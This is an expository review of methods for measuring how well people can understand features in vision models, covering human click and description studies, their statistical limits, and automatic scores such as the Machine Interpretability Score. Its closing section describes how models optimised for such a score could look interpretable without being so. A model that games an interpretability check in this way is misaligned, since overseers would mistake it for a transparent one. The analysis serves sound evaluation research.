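DINOv2 drew the highest confidence but came last for clicks and second to last for descriptions, so confidence is a poor substitute for testing. Other researchers had treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations. In the position paper *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that whether people can understand a model must be measured rather than inferred. They want independent evaluators involved in the test, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

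### How firm is the lead?

The click score treats the heatmap as the truth about where a feature responds, but different methods draw different heatmaps. The team therefore scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from HSIC, a method that measures how strongly the feature's activation depends on each part of the image. All six scores fell, but by different amounts:

| Model | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
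| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11). *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE. This is true of the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but not of the claim that supervised models beat foundation models in general.

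The six-point gap may also be less certain than the p-values suggest, because the tests in the six-model study assume that all responses are independent, although each person gave many. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a smaller study with the same click task, used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between photographs. DINOv3 scored 78.1 and DINOv2 scored 71.2, but the difference was not significant. ViT-B's lead over CLIP is slightly smaller, so it might not be significant under the stricter analysis either.

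The results for descriptions are more robust. The team had scored them with CLIP ViT-B/16, the same kind of model as one of the six under test, so it repeated the scoring with six other models that relate text to images. With every scorer, the two supervised models ranked highest and SigLIP ranked last. But CLIP ranked third with the original scorer and fifth, behind both DINO models, with another called BLIP. Using whole photographs instead of squares, or squares of other sizes, made little difference.

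The revised paper also checks the effect of the autoencoder's random seed, which sets the starting point of its training. Autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn partly different features from the same activations, so a model's score might depend on a lucky run. This kind of check addresses luck in training, but it can't show whether sparse autoencoders suit all six models equally well. If they suit some better than others, the scores partly measure how well the autoencoder suits each model.

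### Does the selection favour supervised models?

The experiment used the features that matter most for predicting ImageNet labels. Supervised models learned to predict labels like these, and the team took their features from the representation just before the final classification. Features at that point may each represent something close to a single class, such as mud turtles. People can find and name a mud turtle in a photograph, as they could with what the output units represented in the experiments by Fel and colleagues.

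The foundation models learned tasks other than classification, so a classifier trained on top of DINOv2 has to recognize a mud turtle from features that developed for other purposes. The most useful ones may include a texture or a type of background. DINOv2 may also have features for depth or object boundaries that people would understand easily, but the experiment would include them only if they helped predict a label.

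This choice makes sense, because an explanation of a decision should cover the features behind it, but it limits the conclusion. The study shows that people have more trouble understanding the features foundation models use to classify ImageNet photographs than those the supervised models use. It doesn't measure how well people understand the foundation models' other features. Selecting features by their importance for another task, such as dividing a street scene into road, cars and pedestrians, would show whether the supervised models are still easier to understand.

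The selection causes a more specific problem for the click task. Each photograph appears with features that helped to classify it, and these often respond to the main object. Someone who ignores the explanation and clicks on the main object may therefore score well. In the 2021 experiment with partly hidden photographs, a strategy of keeping the main object visible gave 63% correct answers without any knowledge of the unit. If supervised models' features lie on the main object more often, clicking there would raise their scores more.

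The paper rejected the older forced-choice task because people could guess correctly more often for some models than for others. The same could be true of clicks. Checking this would again require a control in which some participants click on the photographs without seeing any explanation, and the paper reports no such control. Without it, we don't know how much of ViT-B's score of 86 comes from participants understanding its features.

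The description task doesn't have this weakness, because participants see no new photograph, but it uses a subset of the same features and the same explanations. The two tasks ranked the models similarly (r = 0.84, p = 0.036), which the team takes as a sign that both measure a stable property of the models. However, if the selection favours supervised models, it would favour them in both tasks, which would also make the rankings agree.

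### What goes along with a higher score?

The team compared the six models' scores with several other properties, including their accuracy on ImageNet and their performance on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by what it belongs to) and perceptual grouping (telling which parts belong to the same object).

Other measures concern similarity to human perception. The main test is an odd-one-out task, in which people and models pick which of three images fits least with the others. The judgments can be coarse, as between a buffalo, a spider and grass, or fine-grained, as between two species of butterfly. Another measure is whether models rely on the parts of an image that people attend to.

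The last property is locality, the extent to which a feature responds in only a small part of the image. The table gives the correlations from the paper's first version, with p-values in brackets. THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are collections of human judgments.

| Property of the model | Clicks | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 (0.33) | −0.60 (0.21) |
| Segmentation | −0.54 (0.27) | −0.77 (0.07) |
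| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 (0.82) | 0.09 (0.87) |
| Locality | 0.91 (0.01) | 0.99 (< 0.001) |
| Coarse judgments, THINGS | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.03) |
| Coarse judgments, Levels | 0.71 (0.11) | 0.60 (0.21) |
| Fine judgments, NIGHTS | −0.41 (0.42) | −0.47 (0.35) |
| Fine judgments, Levels | 0.16 (0.76) | 0.26 (0.62) |
| Attention to the same parts | 0.14 (0.80) | 0.21 (0.70) |

The team concludes from these figures that interpretability is unrelated to performance but is related to locality and coarse similarity to human judgments. Six models are too few to support the first conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy and clicks runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with a strong trade-off as well as no relation at all. Four of the six correlations with performance are clearly negative, and the one between segmentation and descriptions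 falls just short of statistical significance.

The first version describes these figures as rank correlations, but with six models and no ties, a rank correlation can't be 0.84 or 0.91. The nearest possible values are 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. Calculating ordinary correlations from the published scores does give 0.84 for THINGS and −0.48 for accuracy. Ordinary correlations depend on the size of the differences between models as well as their order.

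Ranking the models lowers the correlation between clicks and the THINGS judgments of coarse similarity to 0.77 and strengthens the one between clicks and accuracy to −0.75. The two correlations are then about equally strong, and neither is significant. The title *Capability ≠ Interpretability* is right in the sense that the more accurate models did not have clearer features, but the data can't show that capability and interpretability are independent.

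The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Three scores in the revised paper and eleven properties, including two from the appendix, give 33 correlations. Even if no property mattered, one or two correlations would probably have p-values below 0.05. The simplest correction for 33 tests requires a p-value below 0.0015, and in the table only the correlation between locality and descriptions meets that threshold.

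### Locality, and why the 2023 study found nothing

The team had earlier used a formula to measure how close a learned direction is to a single unit. They measured locality with the same formula, replacing the direction's weights with a heatmap's pixel values. For a four-pixel heatmap, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The score doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so two at opposite corners count the same as two next to each other.

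The team also measured whether the bright pixels form groups by recording how much each heatmap could be compressed, since scattered spots take more space to store than one solid patch. In the revised paper, models with more compressible heatmaps had significantly higher agreement between descriptions (−0.88, p = 0.021), but not significantly higher localizability or plausibility.

The explanation for the main result is plausible. Viewers can see where to look in a heatmap with one bright spot, while with a diffuse one they have to guess what the bright areas have in common. But part of the relation may come from noise in the heatmaps, which RISE estimates from random masks. If a feature responds almost equally everywhere, this noise may determine which pixels rank highest, in which case even a person who understands the feature perfectly couldn't predict them.

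*Capability ≠ Interpretability* presents DINOv3 as its encouraging example. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and it scored about nine points higher than DINOv2 for clicks while matching it in ImageNet accuracy. For descriptions, however, the two are practically tied, at 0.260 and 0.259. Locality correlates almost perfectly with description scores across the six models (0.99), so DINOv3's measured locality can't be far above DINOv2's. Most of the nine-point difference must therefore come from something else, and DINOv3 also had more training, better-filtered data and other improvements.

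In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no such relation among single units. Neither the local contrast in a unit's activations nor how rarely it was active predicted its score.

The two results can both be true because the 2023 correlations compare units within one model, while the 2026 correlations compare the averages of six models. Suppose every DINOv2 feature scores about 71 and every ViT-B feature about 86, regardless of how local each one is. If ViT-B's features are more local on average, locality and score will be correlated across the model averages, even though locality makes no difference within either model. In that case, something else about ViT-B, such as its training on labels, could explain both its high locality and its high scores.

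Locality may also have a real effect that the older experiment couldn't detect. Its participants saw no heatmaps and never had to say where a feature was. They compared whole images, so a unit that responds to grass all over a picture could be as easy to understand as one that responds to an eye. In the 2026 tasks, people saw heatmaps throughout, and in one task they had to answer with a location.

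The measurements differ too. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged contrast over the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, most of which hardly activate a given unit, whereas the newer study used each feature's nine most activating photographs. Each unit's score in 2023 also came from only 30 answers, which weakens any correlation. The null results make a strong relation among units unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

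Each of the six models has hundreds of features with both a locality value and at least one click, so the team could check whether locality also predicts the scores within a model. If it does, training differences between the models can't be the whole explanation.

Some evidence suggests that changing a model's activations during training can affect how easy its units are to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that penalizing activation during training, which leaves fewer units active, improved computed measures of how clear and how polysemantic the units are. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also made concepts clearer but led more units to represent the same thing. People did not provide these scores, although the team had compared its measures with human judgments in user studies. The penalty also changes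 what a network learns, so it may help even if naturally sparse units are no easier to understand than others.

### Training a model to see more as people do

If similarity to human judgments makes features clearer, training a model on those judgments should help. Colin, Oliver and Serre raised this possibility in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, presented at the 2026 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, but they didn't train or alter any vision model. The paper reports the click scores of the same six models, based on 228 participants, and the same correlations with human judgments (0.84 for coarse judgments and −0.41 for fine-grained ones), so it adds no independent evidence to the six-model study.

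It does add the figures behind the correlations. All six models agreed with people on 83.5% to 87.8% of fine-grained judgments, but on only 40.8% to 50.7% of coarse ones, where guessing would give 33%. The authors conclude that fine-grained similarity is already close to its limit, and that models have more to gain from organising the world into the broad categories people use. CLIP is a partial exception, as it had the highest coarse similarity, just ahead of ViT-B, but scored six points lower for clicks.

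In the smaller study with the same click task, Colin and colleagues tested an actual intervention. They compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 trained further on the NIGHTS judgments, and analysed the answers of 119 people.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

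The extra training raised DINOv2's click score by almost 16 points, to about the level ViT-B reached in the six-model study. The improvement over both other models was significant (p < 0.001), even with the stricter analysis. This is better evidence than any of the correlations, because the two versions of DINOv2 began as the same model.

It is also surprising, because the NIGHTS judgments are fine-grained, the kind that didn't predict interpretability across the six models. Those models may have been too alike to reveal an effect, since their agreement with NIGHTS spans about four points, while the extra training added almost nine. The training may also have helped by making features more local. When the authors inspected the features, they found them even more local than those of DINOv3.

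The study didn't test a version of DINOv2 given the same amount of further training on something other than human judgments, so it is unclear whether the judgments mattered or whether other training that narrows a model's features would have worked as well. The study also tested only one family of models, and it used only the click task, which doesn't show whether people could describe the new features any better.

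With this gain, ImageNet accuracy fell by seven points. The authors suggest that the features became easier to locate because they depended less on the rest of the scene, and that the classifier was less accurate without this context. They also found the features less visually rich. Apparently, a model can become easier to understand by this measure partly because it represents less.

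## Can a program replace the human raters?

A program can predict how well people will do with a given unit in the forced-choice task, with accuracy close to the highest that the existing human data can confirm. It measures how similar the images look and has no information about what the unit responds to. Researchers have since proposed other automatic scores, but they tested some of them in much smaller human experiments.

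### How alike are a unit's top images?

David Klindt and colleagues started from the idea that a unit is easier to understand if the images that activate it most look alike. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, they defined an interpretability index over a unit's five most activating images:

index = average of sim(x_j, x_k) over all pairs of the five images.

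The printed formula divides the sum by 5 instead of by the number of pairs, which changes the scale but not the ranking of the units. The team tried three kinds of similarity: average colour, category label, and LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in an image classifier.

To check LPIPS against people, the team wrote a program that does the forced-choice task. For each query, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating references, ignoring the weakly activating ones, and it then picks the query with the closer match. The team compared its choices with the human answers for ResNet-50 from 2023. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones.

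This is modest support for the index, because the test checked the similarity measure inside another program, not the index itself. Klindt and colleagues could have used that program's share of correct answers as their score, but it was too often close to 100% to distinguish between units.

They then searched an early layer of a ResNet-50 for directions that score higher than single units. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and people had never judged it. The best method was K-means, which groups images that produce similar activity across the layer and turns each group into a direction. Its directions averaged −0.0159 on the index, higher than single units and the best sparse autoencoder, which averaged −0.0188. The index has no natural unit, so these gaps can't be converted into a difference in human accuracy.

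For most pairs of units, the sum of the two had a lower index than the better unit alone, but for a fair number it had a higher one. Units that already had a high index gained the least.

K-means directions also scored higher than single units in untrained networks, so a higher index doesn't show that a network has learned a feature along that direction. Klindt and colleagues didn't test their directions with human raters. The first large human comparison came later and used directions from a different method.

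### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues published a program that matches human scores much more closely. The program computes a Machine Interpretability Score from the same references and queries as the human task, including the weakly activating references. It compares images using DreamSim, which represents each image by the outputs of several vision models. DreamSim's developers adjusted these models to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

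For each trial, the program

1. computes the similarity f between each query and each of the eighteen references;
2. averages these similarities separately for the strong and weak references;
3. subtracts the weak average from the strong average for each query;
4. converts the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly.

If s(q, E) is the average similarity between query q and a set of references E, and + and − mark the strongly and weakly activating images, then

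D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D / 0.16)).

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The team fitted only one setting, 0.16, to human data, using 5% of the units that people had judged. The paper's formula multiplies D by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. That must be a slip, because D can't exceed 4 and multiplying would therefore limit p to about 0.65, but the paper reports scores of 0.99.

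Take the trial for the feather unit, with an owl and a saucepan as queries, and suppose the similarities are as follows.

| Query | Average similarity to strong references | Average similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Saucepan | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Then D = 0.25 − (−0.15) = 0.40, and dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, so p is about 0.92.

Using probabilities avoids the ceiling that Klindt and colleagues encountered. If D were only 0.1 in every trial, a program that picked the more likely query would score 100%. The Machine Interpretability Score would be 65%, which is probably closer to how people would do when the difference is so small.

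### How well does the score match people?

The score's correlation with the human results from 2023 was 0.98 for models and 0.80 for individual units. The figure for models is the weaker evidence. It covers 14 points from nine models, because people had judged two of the models in several versions of the task, presumably those with less extreme queries. All nine models scored about 80% on the standard version with photographs, while the human scores in the paper's plot range from about 60% to 90%. Much of the correlation therefore probably comes from the harder versions, where both people and the program score lower, and it doesn't show that the program can rank models of similar difficulty.

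Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, support this reading. They did about as well as DreamSim for models, but their correlations for units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. The comparison across models is therefore not a very demanding test, since three such different measures all do well on it.

The result for units is strong given how noisy the human scores are. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated people who answer 30 trials per unit and estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.82. This ceiling is approximate. It would be nearer 0.87 if the units' scores vary as much as they did in the 2023 pilot, though it would fall again if people tend to make the same mistakes on the same trials. Either way, it would be hard to show with the existing answers that another program is better.

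The team also made predictions before collecting new answers. They computed the score for every unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people hadn't yet judged, and chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The high group had an average score of 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then tested these units with 236 people on Mechanical Turk. People did best with the high group, worse with randomly chosen units and worst with the low group, and their accuracy was close to the predicted values.

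Across the new units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human scores. Choosing only the extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, so this figure doesn't mean that the program did better than before. The agreement in actual accuracy is more convincing, because a program that had only fitted quirks of the older answers would not have achieved it.

### What happened with 835 models

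Scoring a model takes less than an hour on average on one graphics card, so the team could score all of the more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The team estimated that the same analysis with human participants would have cost more than a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The best units score about the same in every model, at around 0.95. Models differ mainly in how many poor units they have. In the models with the most varied units, the scores form two groups, one only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A sample of 84 units gives a usable average for such a model, but it provides much less information about the units that people can't predict.

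More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in scores. Many of the 835 models are close variants of the same designs rather than independent cases, so a few low-scoring families could produce much of the trend.

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared layers:

- **Depth:** Scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise through most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth.
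- **Width:** Wider layers score higher, with a correlation of 0.94 for convolution and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalization layers.

The correlation for width comes from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hide the variation within each group. The team measured width relative to other layers, so the result doesn't show that making a whole network wider would help. Wide layers also tend to come later in a network, where scores rise anyway. This rise in scores with depth loosely matches a weak trend in the human data from 2023.

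To see how the score develops, the team trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. The untrained network scored above chance because many of its units respond to colour, which is easy to see. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of gains in the later layers, then fell for the rest of training as accuracy rose. The team hypothesises that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Units whose scores dropped a lot fit this account.

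These results support the finding from human experiments that scale doesn't reliably make units easier to understand, and they strengthen the case that units are harder to understand in more accurate models. The support for the finding about scale is indirect because the main comparison is between interpretability and accuracy, not the number of parameters or training images, and two equally accurate models can differ several-fold in size.

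The team also scored directions learned by sparse autoencoders. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, these directions brought no clear benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, they reached up to 0.922 when the autoencoder had ten times as many directions as the layer had units. Later experiments with human raters found a gain of similar size for directions from another dictionary method.

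### Does the score have the same weaknesses as the task?

The program predicts success at the forced-choice task, so anything that makes the task too easy also raises the score. The effect of elimination appears in the formula itself, because D can be regrouped as

D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)].

The first bracket compares the two queries with the strong references, and the second with the weak ones. In the owl trial, the first is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the second is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so a quarter of the evidence comes from the saucepan's resemblance to images that the unit doesn't respond to. In the corn-detector trial, the program would still do well if the first bracket were zero.

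Elimination helped people more with ResNet-50 than with a vision transformer, so the program's comparison of 835 models may contain the same distortion. Unlike a human participant, the program can leave out the weak references. Recomputing the scores with only the first bracket would show which models' ranks depend on elimination, but the new scores would no longer predict accuracy in the original task.

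The standard score, like the easy human task, uses queries from the extremes of a unit's ranking. The paper also compares models using queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, but its main results on accuracy, layers and training use queries from the extremes.

The program also can't distinguish a feather detector from a bird detector if both have birds among their top images, because it only measures how much whole images resemble each other and forms no hypothesis about the unit. If resemblance alone predicts nearly all the reliable differences between units in human scores, those scores may mostly reflect how alike the images look. People could still be forming correct ideas about the units, because a clear feature also makes images look alike, but the scores provide little evidence that they are.

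### The Monosemanticity Score and SemanticLens

Other automatic scores drop the forced choice and measure the coherence of a unit's images directly, as Klindt and colleagues did. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the Monosemanticity Score, which uses all the images in a dataset instead of only the top few. It averages the similarity s between every two images and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the unit strongly. Let ã be the activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The printed formula for N images is

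score = Σ ã_n · ã_m · s_nm / (N(N − 1)), summed over all pairs of different images.

To give a weighted average, the printed formula should divide by the sum of the weights, but it divides by the number of pairs. The difference is large for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds fully to 1% of the images, which are all practically identical, and not at all to the rest. A weighted average gives it a perfect score of 1, but the printed formula gives 0.0001. Pach and colleagues report scores up to 1.00 for directions that are rarely active, so they almost certainly used the weighted average in their calculation.

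To check the score, 71 people on Mechanical Turk answered 1,000 questions. Each question showed two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing, and the majority of three answers counted as the human choice. People agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore a good guide to large differences but little better than chance for small ones.

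People in this test judge whether the images in a set belong together and don't have to predict anything. The results confirm that their judgments largely match those of the similarity model, DINOv2, but don't show that a person who sees the images can predict how the unit will respond to a new one.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a related measure called clarity, which also depends on how similar a unit's example images are to each other. SemanticLens first crops each image to the part that contributed to the unit's activation, then represents the crops with a model such as CLIP. Cropping should reduce the problem of feathers and birds, because the sky and the branch no longer count towards the similarity. But the cropping method doesn't work for vision transformers, so SemanticLens uses a rougher substitute for them. The transformers'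 lower scores could be partly due to crops that include more background.

### A language model as the participant

Language model researchers have a method that is closer to a real test of prediction. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples of when it is active, and a second step tests how well the description predicts the feature's activations on other examples. OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023, with GPT-4 in place of a human participant. A later version, EleutherAI's Delphi, cut the cost about 150-fold.

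In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to images. They cut each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and had a captioning model describe each one. For each learned direction, a language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating photographs and wrote one sentence about what they had in common. It then used this sentence to predict the activation of each patch in ten new photographs, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

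In one test, the average score was 0.35 with the captions in the right order and −0.01 after the team shuffled them, so the predictions depend on what is in the patches. But every step can lose information. The captions are often generic, and a direction that responds to a particular curve or texture may get a low score only because the captioning model's output omitted it. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the direction and how much from the captions.

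The study with people is too small to settle whether a program can replace human raters. Sixteen of the 21 participants gave usable answers, and they judged only two directions, one for branches and one for water. They saw the photographs instead of captions, described the common feature and then rated patches of new photographs as low, medium or high.

| Direction | Language model | People, on average |
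|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The language model predicted the activations better than the average participant, even though it had only captions. Across 14 photographs, its scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which suggests that the same photographs were easy or hard for both. To replace human raters, a program must identify which directions people understand better, and two directions are too few to test whether the model can do that.

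### Do the automatic scores agree with each other?

Chiaburu and colleagues computed their score and several common measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Only three pairs of measures correlated more strongly than 0.6 in either direction, and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including the language-model score. They concluded that no single measure is enough to verify that people can understand an autoencoder's directions.

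The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence from the Monosemanticity Score is doubtful. The paper uses the formula that divides by the number of pairs, and its scores run from 0.0004 to 0.106, far below the original ones. For each of the nine combinations of vision model and dataset, the score is highest for the autoencoder with the most active directions and lowest for the one with the fewest. The model's original units, which are active on most images, score between 0.060 and 0.061 in all four layers tested. Both results are what one would expect if the score mainly measures how often a unit or direction is active. The two scores might agree better if the Monosemanticity Score were calculated with the weighted average.

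*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. A good measure of learned concepts should be much lower for the last two. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all directions, hardly changed. The score was designed for single directions, so this test is harsher than its intended use, but the result is a reason not to rank whole autoencoders by their average score.

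The Machine Interpretability Score was also above chance for an untrained network. This may be correct, since people can predict the responses of a unit that responds to blue whether or not training produced it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned something meaningful.

### Scoring against labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues replaced similarity with labels that people had already attached to photographs, such as the colours and patterns of birds' body parts. Their program looks for directions that are active when a label is present and inactive when it is absent. It can combine up to three directions for one label, because a label like "striped belly" might be split between one direction for stripes and another for bellies.

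A match of this kind may still be a coincidence of things that occur together. The team therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one labelled attribute changed, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while the bird's pose and background stayed the same. If the matched directions really respond to spots, they should switch on, and those for a solid breast should switch off. The score is

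score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute,

where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. Suppose that, in 100 edited pairs, the "spotted" directions switch on 60 times and off 5 times, and the "solid" directions switch off 50 times and on 5 times. The score is 0.55 − (−0.45) = 1, out of a possible 2. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero.

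This is a much finer intervention than covering part of a photograph with a square, and it can separate causes that the similarity scores cannot. For example, removing the visible feathers from a bird would distinguish a feather detector from a bird detector. Autoencoders with more directions often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, so whether a larger dictionary looks more interpretable can depend on the measure.

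However, the method involves no participants and finds only concepts that someone has labelled. A direction can respond perfectly to spotted breasts even if nobody could guess that concept from its top images. People may also easily recognise a feature that has no label.

### What could go wrong if models are trained on a score

The 2024 paper opens with the observation that researchers can optimise whatever they can measure at scale. Zimmermann and colleagues had the same goal when they released their human dataset in 2023. To train a network directly on the Machine Interpretability Score, researchers would first need a version with a usable gradient. They could also choose between finished models by score, which carries some of the same risks.

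The score's correlation with human answers was measured on networks that nobody had optimised for the score. Training a network to increase the score could do so in ways that rarely occur in ordinary networks. Because the score depends only on the top and bottom of each unit's ranking, a network could fill each extreme with very similar photographs and leave the rest of the range as confusing as before. This might reduce accuracy only slightly, since most of a unit's effect on the network comes from photographs outside those extremes. A unit's score could also rise if the images at the bottom of its ranking were very uniform, which would make elimination easier but reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit.

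Even a real gain in interpretability might not be the kind researchers want. The ResNet-50 that the team tracked during training scored highest after one pass through the training data, when it had learned little. Optimising the score alone would favour networks full of colour detectors. Also requiring accuracy would help, but the network could then perform its difficult computations through combinations of units that each look simple alone.

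In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers might build models that score very well on the metric but whose decisions remain hard to understand, and that mistaking such a model for a transparent one could be a safety risk. Scores based on language models have a similar problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the data used to evaluate explanations of language models that could inflate the scores. A network trained to raise an automatic score would need new tests with people, because the existing human answers don't show whether people can understand units trained this way.
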